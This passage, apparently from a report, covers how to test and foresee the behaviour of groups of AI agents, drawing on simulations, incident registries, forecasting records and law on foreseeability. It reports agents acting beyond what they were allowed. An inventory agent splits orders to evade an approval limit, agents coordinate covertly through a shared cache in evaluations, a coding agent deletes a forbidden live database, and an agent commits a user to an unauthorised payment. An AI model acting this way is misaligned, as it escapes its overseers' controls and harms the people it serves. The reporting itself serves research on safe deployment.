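Engineers can search for hazards systematically even without numerical data. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as empty shelves, and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In the grocery chain, managers set limits for the ordering agent, which sends orders to suppliers and receives stock reports. Next, the analyst considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe.

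| The instruction | Example: "order rice" |
|---|---|
| Does not come when needed | Stock runs low and the agent orders nothing |
| Comes when it does harm | The agent triples its order because of a false report |
| Comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The order goes out before the checking agent has seen it |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps ordering extra after the shortage has ended |

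Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The agent might triple its order because it accepts stock reports that name no source, so the chain could require a warehouse reading before any order above twice the usual size. STPA can identify kinds of failure and the conditions for them, but not how often they occur. It also covers only what is in the diagram, so if the chain leaves other chains' agents out of the diagram, the analysis won't find that those agents treat its big order as confirmation.

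After launch, a group of agents may show signs that it is nearing a threshold. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes how many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. The lettuce market does this. The last column assumes that random events also typically move the price by $1 a day.

| Agents | Size of each swing relative to the last | Days for a swing to shrink to a tenth | Typical deviation from the normal price |
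|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 2.5 | $1.09 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 10 | $1.67 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 22 | $2.29 |
| 240 | 0.96 | 56 | $3.57 |
| 245 | 0.98 | 114 | $5.03 |

Someone watching only the price could see the danger growing without knowing anything about the agents. But the sign appears only if the market approaches the threshold gradually. If the number of agents jumps from 200 to 300 overnight, there is no slow recovery to notice.

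Warning signs also look more predictive in hindsight. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Easley, Lopez and O'Hara, who found that a measure of one-sided trading was abnormal in the hours before the flash crash. The economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed this, finding that the measure peaked after the crash.

### Where the calculations fail

A predicted threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the deployer's estimate of 0.004 could be off by 20 percent in either direction, the true threshold lies between 208 and 312 agents, so the deployer can't tell whether a market of 250 agents is above or below it.

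Getting the model's structure wrong can matter more. Lettuce spoils, so a price deviation doesn't carry over to the next day by itself. Suppose the agents trade grain instead, and deviations do carry over unless the agents correct them. Today's deviation is then (1 − 0.004 × n) times yesterday's. With 300 agents the factor is −0.2, so the swings die out quickly, and the threshold rises to 500 agents. An analyst who used the lettuce formula for 300 grain traders would raise a false alarm.

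The formula also can't predict how severe the effects would be. With 300 agents, it predicts that a $1 deviation would pass $20 within 17 days, by which point at least one seller would be charging nothing for lettuce. Long before then, buyers would run out of money or managers would switch off the agents, but the model doesn't include either possibility.

In chaotic systems, small differences grow quickly, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If a difference doubles every round, an error of a tenth of a cent in the starting price becomes about a dollar after ten rounds. Measuring the price a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten rounds. A forecaster may still be able to predict how often bubbles occur.

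Agents can change the threshold by learning. If 300 agents in the lettuce market notice the swings and react 25% less strongly, each swing is 0.9 times the last and the market calms down. If 200 agents find that reacting 50% more strongly is profitable, the factor rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the swings grow. An update to a model that all of them use could have the same effect overnight, with no change in the number of agents.

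## Testing groups of agents before deployment

A deployer that can't calculate how a group of agents will behave can run them together in a test and observe what happens. Testing each agent alone takes fewer resources but misses behavior that depends on the other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary retailer with three agents, which predict sales, order stock and set prices. When old games consoles become fashionable online, the first agent forecasts that demand will rise by 300 percent. The second orders enough consoles to meet that demand at the current price. The third reacts to the same trend by raising the price 250 percent, and customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

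Both the ordering agent and the pricing agent could have passed their own tests, because each test would probably have held constant what the other agent changes. A test of the ordering agent would probably have used a steady price, and a test of the pricing agent a fixed stock.

### What a group test has to include

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the real agents in a simulated environment, with the models, instructions, tools and memory they will have when deployed. The test also needs the same message channels and controls, such as spending limits.

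Another of their examples shows why the controls matter. An inventory agent tries never to run out of stock, while a cash-flow agent tries to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The inventory agent orders extra, so the cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, and the cash-flow agent starts requiring an executive's approval for anything above $10,000. Finally, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999, and the firm loses its bulk discounts. A test that ended after two moves would show only a large order and a delay, and one without the approval rule would never show the split orders.

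In this example, both agents could score well on their own goals while the firm lost money. The tester therefore has to measure results for the whole firm, such as profit and empty shelves. Comparing these results with those of a single agent or a human team on the same job would show whether using a group helped.

The tester also has to repeat the test, because the same starting point can lead to different results. Suppose the tester runs a one-week simulation of 20 agents 20 times, starting afresh each time, and sees no collective failure. This gives 20 results, one per run, because the agents in each run influence one another. By the earlier calculation for clean records, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent per week. If the tester mistakenly counted each agent in each run separately, the 400 results would put the limit at 0.75 percent.

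### How the number of tests grows

Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more in total. It takes about 60 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on one group's failure rate down to 5 percent, so testing all the pairs this thoroughly would take 11,400 runs, and testing all the groups of three would take 68,400. Reid and colleagues also advise rewording the agents' instructions without changing the meaning, to see whether the group still behaves the same way. Testing five wordings would raise the totals to 57,000 and 342,000 runs.

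Testers don't have to test each of these groups separately, since a run with all 20 agents includes every pair. But if that run fails, they may not know which agents caused the failure. The run may also miss harm that two agents would do together if they seldom interact. A diagram of which agents communicate with each other can narrow the search. If each agent exchanges messages with only three others, testers have just 30 connected pairs to examine, provided the diagram is complete.

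In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues observe that existing tests mostly keep costs down by using simplified simulations. As a result, the system people test is very different from the one they deploy.

### From a sandbox to full use

Both reports recommend testing in stages so that early failures do little damage. The table combines their advice and adds the problems each stage is likely to miss.

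| Stage | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Small sandbox:** a few agents with few tools, cut off from real systems | Misread handoffs and conflicting goals | Effects that need many agents, like the growing swings in the lettuce market |
| **Larger sandbox:** more agents, tools and rounds, added gradually | Thresholds, the spread of errors, poor choices between tools | How real customers and rivals respond |
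| **Injected faults:** deliberate errors and breakdowns | Whether the group contains an error or makes it worse | Faults that nobody thought of injecting |
| **Limited pilot:** real work on a small scale, with extra supervision | Unexpected requests and staff workarounds | Failures that the supervisors prevent, and slow effects such as lost skill |
| **Monitored deployment:** full use, with continued measurement | Rare failures and gradual changes | Harm to outsiders that the firm doesn't measure |

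Testers can inject faults instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. The 2026 report suggests making an agent unavailable, delaying replies, corrupting a result or making two tools return contradictory results. In an example from the 2025 report, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A tester can enter the wrong number in a sandbox, add up the resulting cost of surplus materials, overtime and transport, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart.

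Planting faults in a test measures what happens once a fault has occurred. To predict how often damage will occur, the deployer also needs to know how often the fault occurs. Suppose the agent misreads one chart in 500, and 30 percent of planted misreadings lead to a bad order. The deployer should expect a bad order about once in every 1,700 charts. Measuring the two rates separately takes far fewer full runs than waiting for natural failures, but the estimate is accurate only if the group treats planted errors like real ones.

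A pilot can make agents look better than they are. Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision may hide coordination problems that emerge when people supervise less. A deployer can reduce this risk by recording every correction that a supervisor makes and counting it as a failure of the agents.

Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests when only a few other agents use the same marketplace. Six months later, dozens compete for the same scarce slots, and their strategies have changed. The deployer can update the simulation and compare the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which remains a fixed reference point when the market changes.

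### A market with 400 agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas from a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers ran each experiment five times and scored each purchase with a simple formula:

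U = V × F − P

P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. V is what a fully suitable meal is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $20, a suitable meal for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22, and the same meal without the live music scores −18.

When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. Agents that had to search for businesses themselves did worse. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the total score fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many were listed.

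The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third offer almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the least extreme case it was 4.5-fold (60 against 13.3 percent).

A simpler test could easily have missed this preference. When the researchers changed only the order of businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three positions. A tester who showed these models a complete list would have concluded that order didn't affect their choices. The preference appeared when separate agents replied at different times.

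Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting the first offer partly explains why agents scored lower with longer lists, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. They also expect this habit to lead businesses to invest in answering quickly instead of improving what they sell. The experiment couldn't test this prediction, because neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier results.

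### Six agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenClaw agents with real software and real people. Each agent had its own virtual computer, along with email, lasting memory and access to group chats. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

In one trial, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or very roughly 45,000 words. That usage is modest, but one agent also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, although the researcher's opening question was about coordination.

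The researchers caused the loop deliberately. They designed the trial after an owner shut down one of two agents that seemed to be stuck in a loop. That was a false alarm, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. Other attempts to cause a loop had mixed results. An agent told to watch for changed files stopped sensibly after about three minutes. When the researchers altered the task so that each check changed the file, the agent started two background programs that would never stop by themselves, and reported that the setup was complete.

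Another effect reached beyond the laboratory. A researcher emailed a secret to someone else's agent, then pressed it to delete the message. The agent wiped its own email setup, but the message remained on the mail provider's server. The next day, its owner asked it to post about the previous day, and it described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An outside agent then put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Testing the first agent alone could have revealed that it would wipe its email setup, but not that another agent would accuse it of theft.

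Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur, since one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software faults. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what the agents would have done to one another without people.

### A connection missing from the diagram

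A group test can also reveal connections between agents that their deployer thinks are separate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI evaluations were meant to be isolated from one another, but the agents noticed traces of other agents in a shared package cache, which stores downloaded software. They turned part of the cache into a message board and used it to organise.

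The paper's experiment reproduced this kind of behaviour with four agents. Two each had half of the information needed for a calculation, and the other two had tasks they could finish alone. Nobody told the agents to cooperate or that they shared a place to store notes. The first two still completed their calculation in 49 of 50 trials in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another. When every agent had a private store that looked the same, the first two completed it in none of the 50 trials in either version.

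This is strong evidence that the shared store made the difference, because nothing else changed. The researchers ran the environment with nine models from three companies, so the behaviour is unlikely to be specific to one product. Cooperation was useful here, but agents could also use the store to pass on a false stock report or get around a restriction.

A deployer who mapped only the intended message channels would have found no connection between these agents and might have tested each one separately. Based on this experiment, deployers could check for such connections by running the group with its usual caches, folders and memory, then again with a private copy of these for each agent. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the agents are affecting one another through something they share.

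### How far the results carry over

A simulation helps predict how agents will behave only if they behave similarly in real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, which covers 40 benchmarks, concludes that the realism of a test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. Most of the benchmarks use isolated environments with restricted tools.

The people in a test may also behave differently from real users. Bansal and colleagues generated their customers with the help of a language model. These customers get no value from a meal if one requirement is missing, whereas a real diner might accept a restaurant without live music. Real customers also complain, remember bad meals and tell their friends. Shapira and colleagues used real people but encouraged them to break the system. Ordinary users would probably attack the agents less often and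 might confuse them in ways that experts wouldn't think of.

A deployer can't copy other firms' agents into its own sandbox, so they are hard to represent in tests. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms sharing a platform test their agents together, though rivals may not want to reveal how their agents bargain. Otherwise, a firm can use plausible stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, but copies can hide a failure. In the experiment with emergency vehicles, two copies of the same model would have pulled over to the same side, and the tester would have seen no problem.

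Some results apply across models better than others. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer, but the harm from longer search results varied about 15-fold between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A deployer could reasonably have expected another model of that generation to favour the first offer too, but could not have predicted how much it would lose by doing so. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may favour the first offer less. In its call for research proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects it to be difficult to produce findings about groups of agents that will hold for advanced systems.

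The most direct way to check a simulation would be to record its predictions before launch and compare them with what happens afterward, as OpenAI did for single models. None of the three test beds described here provides such a check. Bansal and colleagues compared their market with a calculated optimum, and Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses. The shared-memory experiment came after the incident at OpenAI, so it helps explain the incident but did not forecast it.

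Until deployers have such comparisons, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. With a factor of 5, a simulated rate of 2 percent becomes 10 percent. If the simulation produced no failures, the adjusted rate is also zero, so it would be safer to multiply the highest failure rate compatible with the results. After 60 runs without a failure, that rate is about 5 percent, which becomes 25 percent. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement. Five may be too small, since OpenAI's worst forecast for a single model was off by much more than a factor of five, and groups of agents are probably harder to predict.

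### Partly sealed agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting how easily problems can spread between a market of AI agents and the rest of the economy. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and its permeability is how much it and the outside economy affect each other. One way to lower the permeability is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. If the agents' market then crashed as share prices did in 2010, less of the damage would spread to the rest of the economy.

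Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully sealed market "would be useless", since agents have to buy and sell things that people want. A stronger objection is that even partial sealing may remove the incentives that lead to harmful behaviour. Reid and colleagues note that another party's agent may behave well in a sandbox but differently in real use, where the incentives have changed.

Suppose 50 firms each put $1,000 into a trial market and can withdraw at most $100 a week. Even if the agents' currency becomes worthless, the firms can lose a total of only $50,000 in deposits. But a firm that rigged prices could take out only $100 a week, which would hardly pay for an hour of a programmer's time, so there might be no rigging in the trial even if the market were easy to rig. If each firm could put in $1 million and withdraw $100,000 a week, rigging might be worth the effort, but the firms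 could lose a total of $50 million.

The missing incentives matter more for owners than for agents. Language models kept prices high in experiments where no real money was at stake, so a sealed market could reveal this behaviour. But owners need a reason to look for loopholes, rewrite instructions and replace agents that earn too little. Testers can therefore learn more from a sealed market about how a given set of agents behaves than about how owners would change that set over time. The organisers could restore some of the incentive by offering a prize for rigging the market.

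They could also raise the limits gradually and watch for trouble at each step. This would work best for problems that grow steadily with the amount of money. If rigging becomes worthwhile only above a certain limit, it might appear suddenly after several steps without trouble.

Keeping the market partly sealed would also require cooperation because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, no single participant controls how permeable it is. A firm that restricts its agents to the trial may lose business to rivals whose agents trade freely, so each firm has a reason to leave unless the others stay. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and probably permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless there is a deliberate change of course.

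## How well people and models have foreseen the effects of AI

Deployers often cannot build a realistic simulation, so they ask experienced people or language models what could go wrong. Researchers can measure this foresight by comparing written predictions with what happened, but few have done so.

### What a fair test needs

To score a prediction, a scorer must know when it was made and what would prove it wrong. For example, events could disprove "In its first year, the ordering agent will at least once order more than twice the usual amount of rice", but not "The ordering agent may cause problems". The scorer must also note the prediction's grade (kind, conditions, rate or instance).

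Forecasts should be judged on their false alarms as well as their misses. Suppose the grocery chain lists 40 possible effects before launch. In the first year, ten of them happen, along with five that nobody listed. The list then covers 67 percent of the effects that occurred, but only 25 percent of its predictions came true. The chain could raise the coverage by listing 400 effects, but its managers could hardly act on so many warnings.

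Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade predictions that state a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6 percent. That forecast would score 0.03 if the catastrophe never happens and 0.70 if it does, while a forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. Judging whether 16.6 percent was a good estimate takes a long record of forecasts rather than a single outcome. In that record, events given about a 17 percent chance should happen about one time in six.

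### Four predictions and what became of them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the example of a robot knocking over a vase to warn that an agent pursuing one goal may badly disrupt its surroundings. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which did real harm, although some involved physical machines such as vehicles and not all were side effects. The 2016 paper was right about the kind of effect but only partly right about the conditions. It attributed the disruption to goals that leave things out, whereas the database's owner had explicitly forbidden changes. It also didn't predict how often such effects would occur or when.

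In *Virtual Competition* (2016), the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned that pricing software could keep prices high without any agreement, especially where a few sellers can see one another's prices. The German petrol stations that adopted such software from 2017 fit this description well, since margins rose only where stations had competitors. Ezrachi and Stucke correctly predicted the kind of effect and its main conditions, but not how much margins would rise. In 2018 the economist Ulrich Schwalbe reviewed research suggesting that such collusion was less quick and easy than lawyers assumed. This was true of programs that learn by trial and error, but not of later language models.

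Hammond and colleagues warned in February 2025 that falsehoods can spread through networks of AI agents. Within months, four agents in the AI Village were searching for a mailing list that one of them had made up. This prediction was easier than the other two because experiments had already shown that information loses accuracy as language models pass it on. The warning also gave little detail about the conditions that mattered in the AI Village, where an empty file sustained the false belief.

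In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more of them than in 2016, and many used AI. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast assumed that a machine that reads scans would replace radiologists, but they also advise other doctors and talk to patients.

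Although three of these four predictions came true, they can't show how often predictions succeed, because people tend to remember and look up the ones that did. The errors also go in both directions. Hinton expected change too soon, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasters who expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and AI experts who expected even less. In November 2024, mathematicians released a set of problems as their "best guesses for challenges that would stump AI". Within months, the best score rose from 2 to 25 percent. A forecaster may therefore need to predict separately what AI will be able to do and how quickly organisations will change because of it.

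### Warnings to investors

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked dated warnings on a much larger scale. American law requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about important risks, and misleading statements can make them liable. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings from before and after each one. They classified harms by the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository and counted a harm as predicted if the company had already warned of that type.

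Companies had warned of the type of harm in 45 percent of the incidents. They had done so for 62 percent of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but for only 1 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's owner, Alphabet, had warned of. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, a type of harm Alphabet had not warned of.

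The gap between system failures and harms to society could arise because some companies issue more warnings than others. To test this, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents from the same year. The gap shrank from 61 to 25 percentage points, so differences between companies and years explain less than half of it. The rest could reflect what companies choose to disclose rather than what they fail to foresee. They have to disclose what matters to investors, but they may leave out a harm they expect if someone else will pay for it.

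The 45 percent figure also overstates companies' foresight because it measures coverage and does not count false alarms. A company that warned of all 24 types every year would score 100 percent. Almost half of the matches confirmed on inspection relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which is at best a prediction of the first grade.

For 68 percent of incidents in 2022, the company involved didn't disclose that type of incident either before or after it happened. That share fell to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm. They may also have added standard wording, as many did for cybersecurity after American regulators issued guidance in 2011. After an incident of a type they hadn't disclosed, companies added a warning or reported the incident only 9 percent of the time.

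### What developers and researchers warn about

Developers who publish an AI model often attach a model card, a page that describes the model and its limits. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 cards. They found 64,116 with a section on risks, but 96 percent of those sections were exact copies of others. They compared the harms that developers mention with those in the research literature and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The table gives each type's share of the total.

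| Type of harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation, probably because these depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The evidence for developers is fairly strong, since the difference is more than fivefold. But the comparison does not test prediction, because many of the incidents were older than the warnings, and developers may seldom mention a harm because they consider it obvious. The researchers' interest in social and economic harm may also prove justified, because such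 harm develops slowly and seldom makes the news.

### Lists of possible harms

Several tools help designers think of harms before launch. For one of these, AHA! (2023), Buçinca and colleagues paired ways an AI system might misbehave with the people it might affect, and asked crowd workers and a language model to describe what could happen. The workers and the model produced 4,113 examples for five imagined deployments, and their combined examples were more varied than those from either alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI used the results and said they found harms they thought they would have missed.

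*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports of related incidents and suggests who might be harmed. Its evaluation collected 895 distinct potential harms from 42 participants, who worked partly with the tool and partly without it. Three raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was. They rated the likelihood that an email assistant would leak other users' messages at 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), student teams each filled in one of three standard questionnaires about an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version interviewed job applicants.

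These three studies judged the lists by their variety, by ratings or by participants' opinions. None compared a list with what happened after a real deployment, and the classroom study could not have, because its chatbots did not exist. The studies show that people can produce more ideas with help, but not that those ideas correctly predict effects.

Later tools focus on more concrete harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means "responsible AI", uses stories of specific harms to try to engage sceptical practitioners. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool in which GPT-4.1 suggests one risk at a time in fewer than ten words. The model is instructed to avoid descriptions like "Creates bias in the system" and write ones like "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality", which would be much easier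 to check a year after launch. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how closely the technology, its operation and its users resemble those of a new product, though even a similar product may still fail in a new way.

A fair test of a language model's foresight would use only systems deployed after the model's training data ends. If a researcher asks a model today what might have gone wrong with a coding agent in 2025, its answer may come from news reports in its training data rather than from prediction.

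### What incident collections leave out

Editors of the AI Incident Database sort submitted reports into separate incidents, including near harms. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles automatically, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns can combine several events into one story. After removing duplicates and reports without harm, Allmendinger and colleagues were left with 6,129 incidents from the monitor and 2,872 from two edited collections. Because the collections are compiled differently, their entry counts are not directly comparable.

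Kumar and colleagues' registry is more useful for studying agents. It contains 487 events made public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation, and separates actual harm from harm that someone only showed to be possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
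| Weakness that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Thirty-eight percent of the records involve real harm, but this share isn't the chance that an agent will do harm. If researchers published another 86 demonstrations like the first 86, the share would fall to 33 percent without any agent becoming safer.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times agents worked without incident, which nobody publishes. If the 92 failures without an attacker came from a million tasks, the rate would be about one in 11,000. If they came from ten billion tasks, it would be about one in 109 million. Both rates would be too low if most failures stay private, as they probably do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that collections based on news reports cannot cover problems that organisations fix privately. Shi and DiFranzo add that an affected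 person may never be told that an agent acted. If an agent cancels a passenger's booking, for example, the passenger may blame the airline.

Reports of near misses are also scarce. Only five of the 92 failures did no real harm, though agents surely come close to causing damage more often than that. Aviation crews can voluntarily report such events to a system run by NASA, but even those reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. Slow effects, such as a loss of skill, are even harder to record because they don't happen on a particular date.

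Collections of failures are better at showing what kinds of failure occur and under what conditions, which also makes them better at exposing gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case involves an attacker who hides instructions in a tool's output, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) replayed reported failures of language-model applications to see whether existing safety filters would have stopped them, and found a significant gap in protection.

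Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera has a conflict of interest because it sells software for controlling agents. Researchers could use its list to find incidents worth checking, but the total is not evidence of how common they are. Kumar and colleagues disclose a similar conflict, since their employer sells security products for agents, but outsiders can at least check the source of each of their records.

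### Hindsight and its opposite

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An engineer who claims to have always known that an agent would delete something may be sincere but making the same mistake.

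Hindsight bias can affect judgements of blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said it should. Others were told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them judged the city negligent. Both groups otherwise had the same information about the risk of a flood.

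An effect is not unforeseeable just because nobody looked for it. A deployer who claims that an effect was unforeseeable should be able to name the methods available at the time and explain why they would not have detected it.

An investigator can guard against both mistakes by mixing the pre-launch documents with those from deployments that went well and giving them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If the reviewers predict trouble in 80 percent of the deployments that failed and 70 percent of those that didn't, warning signs that look glaring after the failure would have been almost useless before it. If the second figure is 10 percent instead, the deployer missed something it could have seen.

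### What the law counts as foreseeable

Courts in many countries hold people responsible for carelessness only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Usually the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Britain's highest court ruled in his favour because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

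The outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. A year later, an English court decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, in which a factory lid had slipped into a vat of very hot liquid and set off a chemical reaction. The liquid erupted and burned a worker. The court found that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, and the worker lost. If the court had asked only whether hot liquid might burn someone nearby, he might have won. The likelihood of harm matters too. In the second of two Australian cases about an oil spill from the ship *Wagon Mound*, the court held that a reasonable person would guard against even a small chance of harm if the harm could be great enough.

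AI agents make it harder to choose how broadly to describe a harm when judging whether it was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Few people would have foreseen that particular deal, but many would have foreseen that an agent free to negotiate might commit its user to spending money. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that courts should use the broader description, under which such failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty to take care, but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the user and the developer. To divide it, Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorised.

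Under American law, those who appoint someone to act for them are liable only for the foreseeable harm that person causes. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, questions whether this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A victim could go without compensation because the agent was erratic. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to put it right. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem for manufacturers, who may have little ability to foresee actions that emerge only in use.

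The problem may shrink as failures become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, because cases of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions have been published, such harm is already something a deployer "knows or ought to know". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise expects negligence claims against users to become easier as the dangers become common knowledge. If they are right, the deletion of a database could become legally foreseeable once it has happened to enough firms, even if the agents behave no differently.

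Legislators have so far kept the foreseeability test. A California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but still lets them present evidence about foreseeability (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025). In England and Wales, a government-sponsored group of experts concluded that existing law can deal with harm from AI, although the cause of a harm may be difficult to prove (Law Gazette).

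Deployers may worry that writing down their predictions will create evidence against them. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already use manufacturers' internal risk assessments to show which hazards they knew about, and argues that courts should treat an AI system's own predictions and logs the same way. But keeping no record is also risky, because a court can consider what the deployer should have known. A dated prediction could help the defence if it showed that the deployer had looked carefully for hazards and taken sensible precautions.
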